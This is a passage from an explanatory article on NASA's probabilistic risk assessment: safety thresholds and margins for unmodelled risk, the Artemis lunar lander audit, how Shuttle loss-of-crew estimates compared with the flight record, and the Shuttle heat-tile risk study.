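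It is less clear that a register would prevent accidents. Mistry supports the proposal by citing the fatal Apollo 1 fire of 1967 and the losses of Challenger and Columbia, and notes that warning signs preceded each one. In those cases people had information that should have worried them, but the organisation misjudged it. Writing an assumption down would help only if its owner had the authority to stop a launch, and was willing to do so, when the evidence no longer supported the assumption.

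### What the analyst presents and what the manager decides

For the Space Station, analysts give managers a description of the question, the assumptions, the numerical results with their uncertainty, the main contributors and a written explanation. They must also explain what the model leaves out, such as heroic crew actions outside approved procedures, which nobody can predict reliably.

Boyer advises analysts not to show the contributors in a pie chart, since a full circle suggests that they have found all the risks. He prefers a ranked bar chart of the contributors that make up, say, the top 80% of the calculated risk. He also shows a sample table, illustrative but clearly modelled on the Shuttle, that links each risk to what the program is doing about it. A debris strike in orbit ranks first, at 1 in 300, and the program responds by adjusting the vehicle's orientation during the flight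 and inspecting it late in the mission. An engine explosion is second, at 1 in 670, and the program plans no further major improvements to address it. Crew error during entry is fourth, at 1 in 1,200, and the program considers the existing training sufficient. Managers can accept a high-ranking risk if they see no good way to reduce it, but the table shows that they have done so.

In Boyer's experience, a PRA mostly confirms what engineers already thought. When it occasionally contradicts them, either they have overlooked something or the model is wrong, and somebody has to find out which before a manager acts on the result.

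NASA's 2004 requirement left the decision with the managers. If the remaining risk was unacceptable under the program's rules, the project manager had to consider changing the design, operations or maintenance. Grant and Lutomski recommend against relying on a PRA alone and include cost, schedule, experience and engineering judgement among the other factors to consider.

One case involved the risk of electric shock to astronauts working near the ends of the Station. Parts of the Station's structure can become positively charged as it moves through the Earth's magnetic field. An astronaut could get a shock only if a metal part of the spacesuit touched the structure while the astronaut's bare skin or damp undergarment touched the inside of that part and the body touched another metal part that was in contact with the charged gas outside.

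The analysts worked with doctors, engineers and the suit's manufacturer to estimate the chance of a shock during a 6.5-hour spacewalk, and compared it with the ordinary risk of losing an astronaut on a spacewalk. They also identified the parts of the suit where a current was most likely to enter, so that engineers could reduce the danger there. They did not estimate how severe a shock would be, so the managers who had to approve the spacewalk needed other advice on whether it could kill.

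## How safe is safe enough, and who decides?

A manager deciding whether to fly needs to know both the estimated risk, such as a 1 in 300 chance of losing the crew, and how much risk NASA accepts on that kind of mission. For crewed flight, NASA sets two levels, usually expressed as the probability of loss of crew. The **safety threshold** is the highest risk it will tolerate for a mission, and the **safety goal** is a lower level that it aims to reach over time.

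To get approval, the builders must meet the threshold, make any further safety improvements that are reasonably practicable, and follow engineering rules that don't involve probability. NASA's managers then weigh all of this, and several of them must agree before anyone flies.

### Why there are two levels

Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues (2014) explain in *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety* that the first version of a spacecraft typically carries more risk than NASA would accept in the long term. Flight experience and analysis can then reduce the risk a great deal. NASA therefore sets a threshold for the risk it will accept at first and a stricter goal for the long term. Few new vehicles would qualify to carry a crew if they had to meet the goal immediately, but without it a program could stop improving its vehicle after the first flight.

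NASA therefore applies the threshold when it decides whether to acquire a system, and applies the goal to repeated missions. A program has to keep working on safety upgrades until it reaches its goal. But the rule doesn't specify how fast, so a program could improve its vehicle very slowly for many years and still comply.

### Leaving room for what the model omits

The threshold applies to the actual risk, but a PRA calculates only the risk from scenarios that the analysts have modelled. The rest is **unknown and underappreciated risk**, which comes from scenarios that the analysts left out or whose risk they underestimated. A program that compares its PRA result directly with the threshold in effect assumes that this risk is zero.

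Dezfuli and colleagues propose subtracting a "safety performance margin" first:

limit on calculated risk = tolerable risk − margin

A NASA review of the Shuttle's history found that the unmodelled risk was at first at least three times as large as the modelled risk. If the same ratio held for a new vehicle with a threshold of 1 in 270, the modelled risk could be at most a quarter of that, so the PRA result would have to be 1 in 1,080 or better.

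The invented numbers below follow one vehicle from early design to routine flight.

| Stage | Tolerable risk | Margin | Limit on calculated risk | Calculated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early design | 0.40% | 0.30% | 0.10% | 0.14% |
| After design changes | 0.40% | 0.28% | 0.12% | 0.11% |
| Engineers discover a new failure scenario | 0.40% | 0.28% | 0.12% | 0.15% |
| After a fix | 0.40% | 0.28% | 0.12% | 0.12% |
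| After years of flights and upgrades | 0.15% | 0.06% | 0.09% | 0.08% |

The early design fails the test, although its calculated risk is far below the threshold of 0.40%. The engineers add controls to reduce the calculated risk. They also make the vehicle more robust against surprises, which justifies a slightly smaller margin for them. Later they discover a failure that nobody had modelled, and the calculated risk exceeds the limit until they fix it. As flights accumulate, the tolerable risk falls to the goal, and the margin shrinks because fewer surprises are left.

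If the engineers could not fix the new failure, the problem would go to more senior managers, who could relax the limit if changes in the program or its organisation justified a smaller margin. This is a weak point in the scheme because nobody can measure the margin directly, so the people running a troubled program may find it easier to argue for a smaller one than to change the hardware.

Dezfuli and colleagues deal with this partly by dividing the work. A company that builds a spacecraft has to show that its calculated risk is within the limit. The NASA program that manages the company sets the limit and has to show that the limit leaves enough room for unmodelled risk. A higher level of NASA sets the threshold and checks the program's argument. Each argument is a **safety case**, which links every claim about the system to its evidence.

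In 2014, NASA's thresholds did not specify how to allow for unmodelled risk, and the safety office at headquarters was still looking for a way to set the margin from historical data.

### As safe as reasonably practicable

A vehicle that meets the threshold may still have a serious flaw that would be cheap to fix. Dezfuli and colleagues consider it ethically problematic to leave such a flaw unfixed, so they require a system to be as safe as reasonably practicable, however low its risk already is. US radiation rules and British health and safety law impose similar duties.

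The duty to improve safety ends where a further gain would do disproportionate harm to cost, schedule or technical performance. The hydrazine leak has a 1 in 9,800 chance of destroying the spacecraft, so the design would easily meet a hypothetical threshold of 1 in 1,000. But protecting the wiring would cut the risk to about 1 in 100,000, and the project would have to do it if it took only a few metres of shielding. Halving the upstream leaks as well would remove only another 5 in a million, so the project could reasonably decline to do that if the new pipes delayed the launch by a year.

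No formula defines "disproportionate". Dezfuli and colleagues say that safety should carry more weight than cost, schedule or technical performance, but otherwise leave the decision to engineering and management judgement. A manager with a fixed launch date may consider almost any delay disproportionate, so the duty probably constrains managers least when the schedule is tight.

### The limits in numbers

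NASA's requirements for commercial crew missions, in which a private company carries astronauts to the Space Station, set a limit of 1 in 270. NASA's much looser limits for landing on the Moon appear in a March 2026 audit by its Office of Inspector General (OIG), an independent watchdog inside the agency. Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency's management of moon lander risk* gives the thresholds for the first two Artemis landings. Wall's (2026) *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?* gives the auditors' figure for commercial crew, which differs from 1 in 270.

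| Mission | Limit on loss of crew | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial crew mission | 1 in 270 | NASA's commercial crew requirements |
| Commercial crew mission of 210 days | 1 in 200 | OIG audit, reported by Wall |
| Artemis landing, lunar operations only | 1 in 40 | OIG audit, reported by Spaceflight Now |
| Artemis landing, launch to splashdown | 1 in 30 | OIG audit, reported by Spaceflight Now |

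NASA tolerates about seven or nine times as much risk on a Moon landing as on a trip to the Station, depending on which commercial crew figure is used. If every landing carried a 1 in 30 risk, the chance that at least one crew would die in ten landings would be 29%. A 1 in 30 risk may be tolerable for a first landing, but it would be hard to accept for the permanent base NASA plans to build.

The two lunar limits imply a third, for everything outside lunar operations. The crew survive the whole mission only if they survive both parts, so the survival probabilities multiply:

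1 − 1/30 = (1 − 1/40) × (1 − x)

This gives x = 0.0085, or about 1 in 117, for the launch, the trips to and from the Moon and the return through the atmosphere. Neither Spaceflight Now nor Wall mentions a separate limit for these phases, so 1 in 117 is only an inference from the other two limits. Because those limits may be rounded, this figure could lie between about 1 in 106 and 1 in 130, if NASA's exact values were anywhere from 1 in 29.5 to 1 in 30.5 and from 1 in 39.5 to 1 in 40.5. Lunar operations take up about three-quarters of the allowed risk throughout that range.

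The 1 in 30 and 1 in 40 are limits, though Wall describes them as the auditors' estimates of the risk, and a vehicle could turn out safer or more dangerous. New Space Economy reports that, according to the audit, current estimates put SpaceX's lander within these limits. How reassuring this is depends on whether the estimates allow for unmodelled risk. If the actual risk were four times the calculated risk, the ratio from the early Shuttle, the calculated risk for lunar operations would have to be no more than 1 in 160 to keep the actual risk within 1 in 40.

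### Risk-informed decisions

A risk-based decision depends only on whether the estimated risk is within a set limit. If the limit were 1 in 270, a vehicle with an estimated risk of 1 in 271 would fly, and one at 1 in 269 would not. NASA describes its decisions as **risk-informed**, meaning that the manager considers the estimate together with other evidence and uses her judgement about how to trade safety against cost, schedule and performance.

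Some other evidence comes from engineering rules. Failure tolerance requires a system to survive a given number of failures, however unlikely, and safety factors give structures a margin of strength. Tests can reveal problems that nobody put in the model, and an engineer who disagrees with a decision may know something the analysts do not.

These checks are most useful where a PRA is weakest, such as in accounting for management failures. On its crewed test flight, Boeing's Starliner capsule lost some of its ability to manoeuvre as it approached the Space Station. Investigators found a combination of hardware failures, gaps in testing and certification, leadership missteps and cultural breakdowns. NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, even though nobody was hurt.

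A fixed limit is easier to enforce than a risk-informed decision process, because a manager who may weigh many factors can nearly always find one that supports what she already wanted to do. Risk-informed decisions work only if someone outside the program can examine her reasons.

### An elevator with no alternative

NASA has hired SpaceX and Blue Origin to develop landers that will carry astronauts between lunar orbit and the Moon's surface. The OIG's auditors credited NASA with controlling contract costs and taking steps to reduce hazards. They also found several safety problems that a low estimate of total risk could easily hide.

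SpaceX's lander is a version of its Starship spacecraft and stands 171 feet tall. Astronauts will descend about 115 feet from the crew cabin to the ground in an external elevator. If the elevator fails while they are outside, they have no other way back in. NASA requires the landers to tolerate at least one failure without a catastrophe. SpaceX is building redundant mechanisms into the elevator, but NASA's lander program still tracks elevator failure as a top risk. The program is working with the company on another way into the vehicle.

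Suppose, for illustration, that the elevator would strand a crew on 1 landing in 2,000. That is only 2% of the 1 in 40 risk allowed for lunar operations, and a manager who looked only at the total might decide to leave the elevator alone. The failure-tolerance rule requires her to consider what the crew would do if the elevator stuck. Redundant motors may not be enough, because lunar dust or a tilted vehicle could jam both at once, which is called a common cause failure.

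The auditors warned that Starship's momentum could tip it over after landing. Slopes near the Moon's south pole reach 20 degrees, but NASA's requirement covers a tilt of only 8 degrees. Blue Origin's 53-foot lander, Blue Moon, could also exceed its tilt limit, which might stop the crew from using the hatch. Its astronauts will have stairs because they descend only six feet.

### Who flies the lander?

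NASA requires that crews be able to take manual control in every phase of flight. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026) reports that NASA and SpaceX disagree about whether Starship meets this requirement, and that NASA's tracking showed the problem getting worse. Blue Origin had not yet made its main decisions on manual control.

The auditors worried that if the two sides did not agree before the critical design review, when engineers settle the detailed design, automatic landing might become the only option. Changing the design later would take time, so SpaceX might ask NASA to waive the requirement. NASA had already granted the company a waiver for Crew Dragon, the capsule that flies to the Space Station. But SpaceX had flown a cargo version of Dragon for years before carrying people, and the lander will have no such record.

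A PRA can't easily settle this dispute, because a pilot may be most valuable in a situation that the software's designers did not foresee, and analysts have no good estimate of how often that will happen. If they compared only the chance that the automatic system fails with the chance that a pilot makes a mistake, the automatic system might well look better. Manual control also protects the crew only if they have practised it. NASA feared that SpaceX's training facilities would be inadequate for this, according to Payload's summary of an earlier report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor.

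In May 2026, after NASA had changed its plans for Artemis, NASA OIG's *Examining the Commercial Lander Services Powering NASA's Return to the Moon* again listed the disagreement as unresolved.

### Test flights that leave out the hard parts

Each company has to land a vehicle on the Moon without a crew before it lands astronauts there. NASA's original contract allowed SpaceX to use a "skeleton" version of its lander for this test and did not require the lander to take off again. NASA later required it to lift off and fire its engines, though not to reach orbit. Blue Origin's test includes reaching orbit. Neither company has to demonstrate the full return, in which the lander climbs to orbit and docks with the spacecraft that will take the crew home.

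The test vehicles also aren't required to have life-support systems or airlocks, and SpaceX's doesn't need an elevator. NASA officials told the auditors that they had left out life support after carefully considering risk, cost and schedule. The auditors replied that NASA would lose the chance to learn how lunar dust affects the equipment and whether the elevator works on a slope. The lighter test vehicles would need less propellant, so the companies would not fully test the long series of refuelling flights that a real mission requires.

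Such a test gives a risk analyst less evidence than one full success would. She can use it to update her estimates for the landing engines and navigation, but not for the elevator, the airlock or the climb to orbit. If she recorded "one flight, no failures" for the whole lander, she would lower her estimate of its risk too much.

### No rescue

NASA cannot rescue a crew stranded in space or on the Moon, according to the summary page of NASA OIG's audit *NASA's Management of the Human Landing System Contracts*. New Space Economy reports that officials ruled out a rescue capability on the early missions because it would need extra supplies, a safe place for the crew to wait, and another spacecraft ready to launch quickly. Officials also said that keeping spare vehicles ready would be expensive.

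In a PRA, this decision changes the end states. If the event tree has a rescue branch, a lander engine that won't start on the surface might lead to loss of mission. Without that branch, every such failure ends in loss of crew unless the astronauts can repair the lander. New Space Economy reports that the lander is already the largest contributor to the risk of losing the crew on the planned landings.

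Engineers also study what a crew could do after a disaster such as a fire. The auditors found that these crew survival analyses come too late in the design to influence the hardware much. The analyses also consider only one catastrophe at a time, even though a second failure is quite plausible in a vehicle damaged by fire. They do not cover how the crew would stay alive for days after the immediate danger has passed.

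The auditors made five recommendations. On crew safety, they asked NASA to look for lessons in the Crew Dragon waiver and to extend the survival analyses to longer emergencies. NASA agreed to both. Neither would by itself put an elevator on the test flight, settle who controls the landing or provide a way to rescue the crew.

### The advisory panel's warnings

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress set up after the Apollo 1 fire, advises NASA's Administrator and Congress but cannot stop a flight. In its annual report of February 2026, it judged Artemis III, then planned as the programme's first landing, "high risk". According to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Warns of "High Risk" for Artemis III*, the panel objected to the mission's "stacking of firsts", which would include the first use of the Starship lander and new spacesuits, the first refuelling of a lander in space,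 and the first landing near the lunar south pole.

The panel based this verdict on worries about how the new elements would combine, rather than on a probability. A PRA of an untried system is least reliable on this point, because nobody has seen the elements work together. The panel also doubted that SpaceX could have the lander ready within a few years, and called the physics of landing such a tall, narrow vehicle on rough ground "questionable at best".

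Within days, on February 27, NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman changed Artemis III to a test in Earth orbit, planned for 2027, in which a crew will practise docking with one or both landers. The first landing is now Artemis IV, planned for 2028. The panel had recommended re-examining the mission in this way, but its recommendation may not have caused the change. In a statement that NASA released with the panel's report, Isaacman said that the agency was already on the way to making changes and that the report added urgency.

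The new plan removes only some of the firsts from the landing. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (2026) reports that panel members praised Isaacman's changes at their October 22 meeting but said they would soon formally recommend re-examining Artemis IV. Charlie Precourt, a panel member and former astronaut, pointed out that NASA still required only one landing without a crew and did not require that lander to return to lunar orbit. The lander would also be the first to use extremely cold propellants on the Moon's surface, at a site with fewer ways to abort than Apollo had.

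Precourt said the panel had heard that one landing would need 22 launches to supply the propellant. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied that the number was six to eight. Spaceflight Now's March article on the audit had estimated 10 to 20 tanker flights. If each launch had a 98% chance of success, the chance that every launch succeeded would be 64% for 22 launches and 87% for seven. More launches mainly threaten the schedule, because SpaceX could replace a lost tanker and the crew would still be on Earth. Delays could still affect safety if they left less time for testing.

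On October 23, the day after the panel's meeting, Isaacman said in prepared remarks at Kennedy Space Center that NASA would not "delude" itself that more time, more money and fewer flights make its work safer (Cowing, 2026, *Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026*). He was not replying directly to the panel, which agrees with him in part. Its planned recommendation also calls for a steady pace of missions, and frequent flights do reveal faults and give analysts better data. But the panel is concerned with what NASA should test before it puts people on board, and frequent flights won't reveal faults in the elevator if they leave it out.

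### Who accepts the risk, and what the crew is told

The companies have to deliver landers that meet their contracts, but NASA OIG's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks* makes clear that NASA is ultimately responsible for the crew's safety.

NASA's rules for managing space flight programs, NPR 7120.5, divide responsibility for accepting risk among several people. When a danger to human life remains, the manager in charge of the program or operation must formally accept the risk. The agency's technical authorities, who are senior engineering, safety and medical officials funded independently of the program, must agree that the risk is acceptable. An engineer who disagrees can file a formal dissent, which can go as far as the Administrator. Managers bring together the remaining issues for each launch at a flight readiness review.

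The people who will take the risk, or an official who speaks for them, must also formally consent. The crew must therefore know the main dangers, but the rule does not tie their consent to a particular probability. For a lunar landing, the audit has already published much of the essential information, including the 1 in 30 limit and the lack of a way to rescue the crew.

Consent is a limited safeguard because astronauts who have trained for years have strong reasons to say yes, and they depend on the same analysts and engineers as the managers do. They may also have to wait for some of the information they need. In October 2026, CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026) reported that NASA would not choose between the two landers until tests made one the obvious choice. Until then, the crew of Artemis IV cannot know whether they will get back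 into the lander by elevator or by stairs.

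## How well have the estimates matched what happened?

Managers and astronauts rely on risk estimates when they accept a risk of 1 in 30 or 1 in 270. The Space Shuttle offers the best check on such estimates, because NASA and its contractors assessed it many times and flew it 135 times between 1981 and 2011. Two of those flights, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, ended in the loss of the vehicle and crew. That rate of one loss in 67.5 flights is many times what NASA expected before the first launch, but fairly close to most of the formal assessments made after Challenger.

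### Thirty years of Shuttle estimates

*NASA Puts Shuttle Mission's Risk at 1 in 100* (New York Times, 2005) lists the odds that NASA officials gave over the years. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) plots the main studies on one chart. *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview* (Hamlin, Canga and colleagues) describes NASA's most complete model, to which almost 200 engineers, astronauts, instructors, analysts and managers contributed.

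| Date | Who made the estimate | Basis and scope | Chance of losing vehicle and crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first flight | NASA | Early estimate | 1 in 500 to 1 in 5,000 |
| Before Challenger | Wiggins | Early study | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Before Challenger | Weatherwax | Early study | 1 in 35 |
| Before Challenger | NASA managers | Opinion | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1988 | NASA officials | Return to flight after Challenger | 1 in 50 |
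| Before Galileo's launch in 1989 | Contractors | Ascent only | 1 in 78 (median) |
| 1995 | SAIC, a contractor | Whole mission, without impacts in orbit | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | NASA | Limited scope | 1 in 234 |
| Early 2000s | NASA | Revised assessments | 1 in 123 |
| July 2005 | NASA | Rough figure after Columbia | 1 in 100 |
| 2006 | NASA | Whole mission, without docking or rescue | 1 in 67 |
| 2009 | NASA | Whole mission, with docking and rescue | 1 in 85 |
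| 2011 | NASA | Final vehicle | 1 in 90 |

The 1998 figure is from Benjamin and colleagues. The New York Times gives 1 in 254 for the same year.

Some of the differences come from what the analysts left out. The 1995 assessment, the most thorough of the Shuttle in the 1990s, did not count impacts by meteoroids and orbital debris. The National Academies' *Risk Management Strategy* (1997) added them at 1 in 200, the highest risk of this kind that NASA allowed on any mission, which raised the mean estimate from 1 in 131 to 1 in 79. In 2009 Hamlin and colleagues ranked these impacts as the largest single danger, at 1 in 277 per flight, or 31% of the total.

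### What two losses can rule out

If the risk had been the same on every flight, the binomial distribution would give the chance of losing two or more vehicles in 135 flights.

| Risk per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of two or more losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 1 in 5,000 | 0.03 | 1 in 2,800 |
| 1 in 500 | 0.27 | 3% |
| 1 in 234 | 0.6 | 11% |
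| 1 in 131 | 1.0 | 28% |
| 1 in 90 | 1.5 | 44% |
| 1 in 35 | 3.9 | 90% |

The managers' figure, which Feynman attacked after Challenger, is far too low to fit the flight record, and even the highest risk in the range NASA gave before the first flight fits poorly. But the record doesn't show which of the other estimates is most accurate. At 90% confidence, two losses in 135 flights are compatible with any constant risk from about 1 in 22 to 1 in 380, a range that includes every formal estimate from 1988 onwards and Weatherwax's early 1 in 35.

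Hamlin and colleagues write that their estimate of 1 in 85 "highly agrees" with the flight history, which then stood at two losses in 129 flights, or 1 in 65. This agreement is weaker support than it sounds, because the analysts built their model after both accidents and used what NASA had learned from them. The estimate was also for an improved Shuttle, whereas the losses came from earlier, more dangerous versions.

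The improved Shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without a loss. The chance of that was 78% if the risk of loss was 1 in 90 per flight, and would still have been about 10% if the risk had been as high as 1 in 10.

### Looking back at the first flights

Near the end of the Shuttle program, NASA's safety analysts reassessed how dangerous the early flights had been. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) used the then-current PRA model, which incorporated 30 years of flight experience, to recalculate the risk at important points in the Shuttle's history. Each calculation had to reflect the vehicle as it was at the time. On the first flight, for example, the boosters had the joint design that later failed on Challenger, and the crew could not inspect the heat shield in orbit.

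The estimated risks were far higher than anyone at NASA had said in 1981. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, quotes a Florida Today report that puts the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen, including Challenger's last. Benjamin and colleagues cite a figure of 1 in 12 for the first flight, from the same line of work.

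An engineer might expect the risk to fall a little with each flight. Hamlin found that it moved in steps instead, and that it hardly improved over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with the main dangers. Benjamin and colleagues give the size of the largest steps:

- The redesign after Challenger cut the total risk by about 40%, which would take it from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 17.
- In the late 1990s NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external tank, in order to comply with a federal directive. More foam then hit the orbiter, and the total risk rose by about 80%.
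- The changes after Columbia cut the risk by about 35%.

Hamlin and colleagues estimate that the changes after Columbia reduced the risk from debris during ascent from 1 in 250 to 1 in 840. They credit half of the reduction to a tank that shed less foam, and half to the ability to inspect and repair the heat shield in orbit or send a rescue mission. After Columbia, engineers also learned that the panels on the front edge of the wing were more fragile than they had assumed. This would have roughly doubled the estimated risk from impacts in orbit, including meteoroid strikes, but inspection and rescue offset the increase.

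The retrospective estimates may be somewhat too high. If the risk of losing a Shuttle had been 1 in 9 per flight and then 1 in 10, the chance of completing the first 24 flights without a loss, as the Shuttle did, would have been only 7%. Luck could explain this, but hindsight may also have raised the estimates, since analysts who know that a joint failed may find it hard to believe that the failure was ever unlikely.

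The retrospective estimate of the risk on the first flight, 1 in 12, is about 40 times higher than NASA's most pessimistic early figure, 1 in 500. Ignorance of the two later accidents explains only part of the difference, although John Shannon, the Shuttle program manager, told Florida Today that "there was no way to know at the time" what the real risk was. Benjamin reran the calculation as if Challenger and Columbia had never happened, giving booster failure and debris strikes the much lower probabilities that analysts assigned to them at the end of the program. The estimated risk fell to about 1 in 42. Not knowing about the accidents therefore accounts for a factor of about 3.5, and other causes account for the remaining factor of 12.

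Analysts in 1981 could not have reproduced the 1 in 42 estimate, because the model behind it still relied on 30 years of data about other components. But Weatherwax had estimated 1 in 35 before Challenger, so NASA could have known that the Shuttle was dangerous, even if nobody could have known the exact risk.

### Why new vehicles surprise their analysts

A PRA is likely to miss accidents like Challenger's and Columbia's, in which one part damaged another that it was not supposed to interact with. In Challenger's booster, hot gas escaped through a joint and reached the fuel tank. On Columbia, foam fell off the tank and broke the wing. A model that followed the intended connections between systems would not have shown these links. Tests of separate parts seldom reveal such effects, and NASA could not afford to fly whole vehicles often enough to find them beforehand.

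NASA's safety margin is meant to leave room for this unknown and underappreciated risk. Dezfuli and colleagues class both Shuttle accidents as underappreciated because engineers knew that joints leaked and that foam fell but did not understand what either could do. A risk that is too low in the model only because nobody has analysed it in detail does not count as underappreciated, since further ordinary analysis would correct it.

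Benjamin and colleagues tried to measure this hidden risk. For launch vehicles they had plenty of failures to work with, 390 in 4,378 attempts between 1957 and 1999. They estimated each system's early risk from all causes and divided it by the early risk from causes that were already understood.

| System | Early total risk as a multiple of the known risk |
|---|---|
| Molniya and Soyuz rockets | 10 |
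| Nuclear reactors | 4 to 10 |
| Shuttle, before its 25th flight | 5 |
| Atlas rocket | 3 |
| Delta rocket | 1 |

The Soviet engineers behind Molniya and Soyuz worked under extreme time pressure. Delta did well because its designers started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced its unreliable parts. Thor had failed on five of its first ten launches. Across the launch vehicles, total risk typically halved after about 40 flights, as engineers fixed unexpected problems after they appeared.

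The reactor figure compares WASH-1400's estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years with three accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide. This comparison is looser than the others because WASH-1400 covered American plants, while two of the accidents happened in Ukraine and Japan.

Benjamin and colleagues use these histories to propose the size of the margin for a new system, expressed as a ratio to the calculated risk. The ratio depends on how the organisation works as well as on the hardware. The last column applies each ratio to the commercial crew limit of 1 in 270.

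| Hidden risk as a multiple of calculated risk | When it applies | Calculated risk needed to meet 1 in 270 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 flights of the same or an equivalent system, with risk no longer falling | 1 in 270 |
| 1 | Familiar technology, little time pressure, safety ahead of cost and schedule | 1 in 540 |
| 2 | New technology and significant time pressure, but safety still comes first | 1 in 810 |
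| 4 | The same, but cost or schedule matters at least as much as safety, and management is hierarchical | 1 in 1,350 |
| Up to 9 | Extreme time pressure and technology far beyond the builders' experience | 1 in 2,700 |

Hidden risk is estimated as a multiple of known risk because a good fix often protects against more than the accident that prompted it. The inspections introduced after the Columbia accident, for example, also helped protect against meteoroid damage. Reducing the known risk should therefore reduce the hidden risk as well.

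The table is a reasonable starting point, but it is based on only a few programs. The difference between 2 and 4 is a judgement about how the Shuttle might have fared if its managers had put safety first, and no program tested that. The Shuttle's multiple also includes only the two hazards that killed crews. Other hazards may have been just as likely but never happened, in which case the true multiple was higher. Managers would also have to describe their own management as hierarchical and driven by schedule before they applied the larger margin, and few are likely to do so.

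### The heat tiles

Critics of PRA often point to the Shuttle's early estimates, but defenders have a good counterexample in a study of the tiles that protected the orbiter from the heat of re-entry. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell of Stanford University and her graduate student Paul Fischbeck delivered the study to NASA in December 1990, twelve years before foam destroyed Columbia.

After Challenger, NASA asked Paté-Cornell to analyse some part of the Shuttle. According to *Stanford scholar looks at risk and reality* (Ruvinsky, 2003), she passed over the O-rings because she expected NASA to work on them exhaustively anyway, and she wanted to "try to get the next one".

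NASA already had reason to worry about debris. Its design rules required that the external tank shed none, but according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, technicians had to replace more than 300 tiles after the first flight in 1981. In December 1988, Atlantis landed with heavy damage to the tiles on its lower right side, which NASA's *Orbiter TPS Damage Review Team* investigated. Johnson (2012), in *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report*, lists it as the most severe tile damage of any flight from which a crew returned.

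Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck studied roughly the first 30 flights. In *Risk Management for the Tiles of the Space Shuttle* (1994), they describe how they divided the orbiter's surface into zones and estimated four probabilities for each. In simplified form,

Pr(loss of orbiter) = Pr(tile comes off) × Pr(neighbours follow) × Pr(heat burns through) × Pr(critical system fails)

Each factor depends on the ones before it. A tile may come off because debris hits it or because technicians bonded it badly. Heat is more likely to burn through the skin if the gap is large, and a hole matters most if it lies over something the orbiter needs for landing.

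A tile in a hot area may therefore matter less than one in a cooler area, so inspectors who rank tiles by temperature alone may start with the wrong one. Suppose, with invented numbers and ignoring the neighbouring tiles, that a tile in the hottest zone comes off on 1 flight in 10,000. Heat then burns through half the time, but destroys something critical in only 5% of those cases, so the risk is 1 in 400,000 per flight. Another tile sits above the hydraulic lines, in a cooler zone where debris often strikes. It comes off on 1 flight in 2,000, heat burns through 20% of the time, and half of those burn-throughs destroy something critical. Its risk is 1 in 20,000 per flight, 20 times higher.

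About 15% of the tiles accounted for about 85% of the risk, so the average one of these critical tiles carried about 32 times as much risk as the average tile outside the group. Some of the critical tiles were not in the hottest areas. Paté-Cornell and Dillon later reported that the tiles on the underside together contributed about 10% of the risk of losing a Shuttle.

Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck recommended that NASA check the bonds of the most critical tiles and reinforce the insulation on the tank and boosters wherever a loose piece could hit those tiles. They calculated that these improvements could cut the risk from tile failure by about 70%. If tile failure accounted for 10% of the Shuttle's overall risk, this would have reduced the overall risk by about 7%.

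By then, only two tiles had come off in flight, and neither loss had damaged the skin underneath. One tile had a weak bond, and the other was probably hit by insulation from the tank. Two losses were too few for a purely statistical study to show much. The chain of probabilities let the analysts use what engineers knew about heat, debris and the layout of the orbiter. It also linked the work of two NASA centres, Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the tank, and Kennedy Space Center, which looked after the tiles.

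NASA followed some of the advice. According to Stanford Magazine's *Diagnosing the Shuttle Disaster* (2003), Kennedy's managers did special tests on the critical zones, and Paté-Cornell heard that Marshall had attached the foam more securely. She was also told that managers at Johnson Space Center had decided the report gave them no reason to change anything. By 1994 NASA was using the risk ranking and temperature charts to set maintenance priorities. Fischbeck continued the work by studying debris strikes on the first 50 flights, according to the Indiana Daily Student's *NASA report warned debris could damage tiles* (2003).

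On January 16, 2003, a piece of foam broke off Columbia's tank 81.7 seconds after launch and breached the front edge of the left wing. The breach caused the orbiter to break up during re-entry on February 1, according to the investigation board's account, published by Spaceflight Now.

The tile study identified the source of the danger and recommended work on it. But the foam hit a panel of reinforced carbon-carbon, a different material from the tiles that Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck had ranked, so their map would not have led an inspector to check that panel. The advice to stop foam from coming loose was more robust than the ranking, because it would have helped wherever the foam hit. The change of process in the late 1990s probably undid much of whatever Marshall had gained by reinforcing the foam.

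The study may also have understated how much the heat shield mattered. A manager with a limited budget might not have found its estimate of 10% of the total risk persuasive. NASA's 2006 assessment attributed about 27% of the total risk to debris during ascent. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the later one covered the whole heat shield and a tank that shed more foam.

During Columbia's last flight, NASA knew that debris had hit the orbiter and concluded that the strike did not endanger the crew. An average over all flights was of little use because the analysts needed the chance of a disaster given that strike. They used a damage model called Crater, which the board later judged inadequate, as Spaceflight Now reported. Paté-Cornell told the Los Angeles Times, in *Scrutiny on NASA Decision Process*, that NASA's conclusion had been acceptable. She would have said that the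 chance of an accident had "slightly increased", but not that the flight was doomed.

### Artemis I, Crew Dragon and Starliner

NASA has since published estimates for three new spacecraft before important test flights.

| Flight | Estimate | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Crew Dragon, first crewed flight, 2020 | 1 in 276, loss of crew | The crew returned safely, and Crew Dragon entered regular service. |
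| Artemis I, without a crew, 2022 | 1 in 125, loss of the spacecraft | The capsule returned, but its heat shield lost charred material in an unexpected way. |
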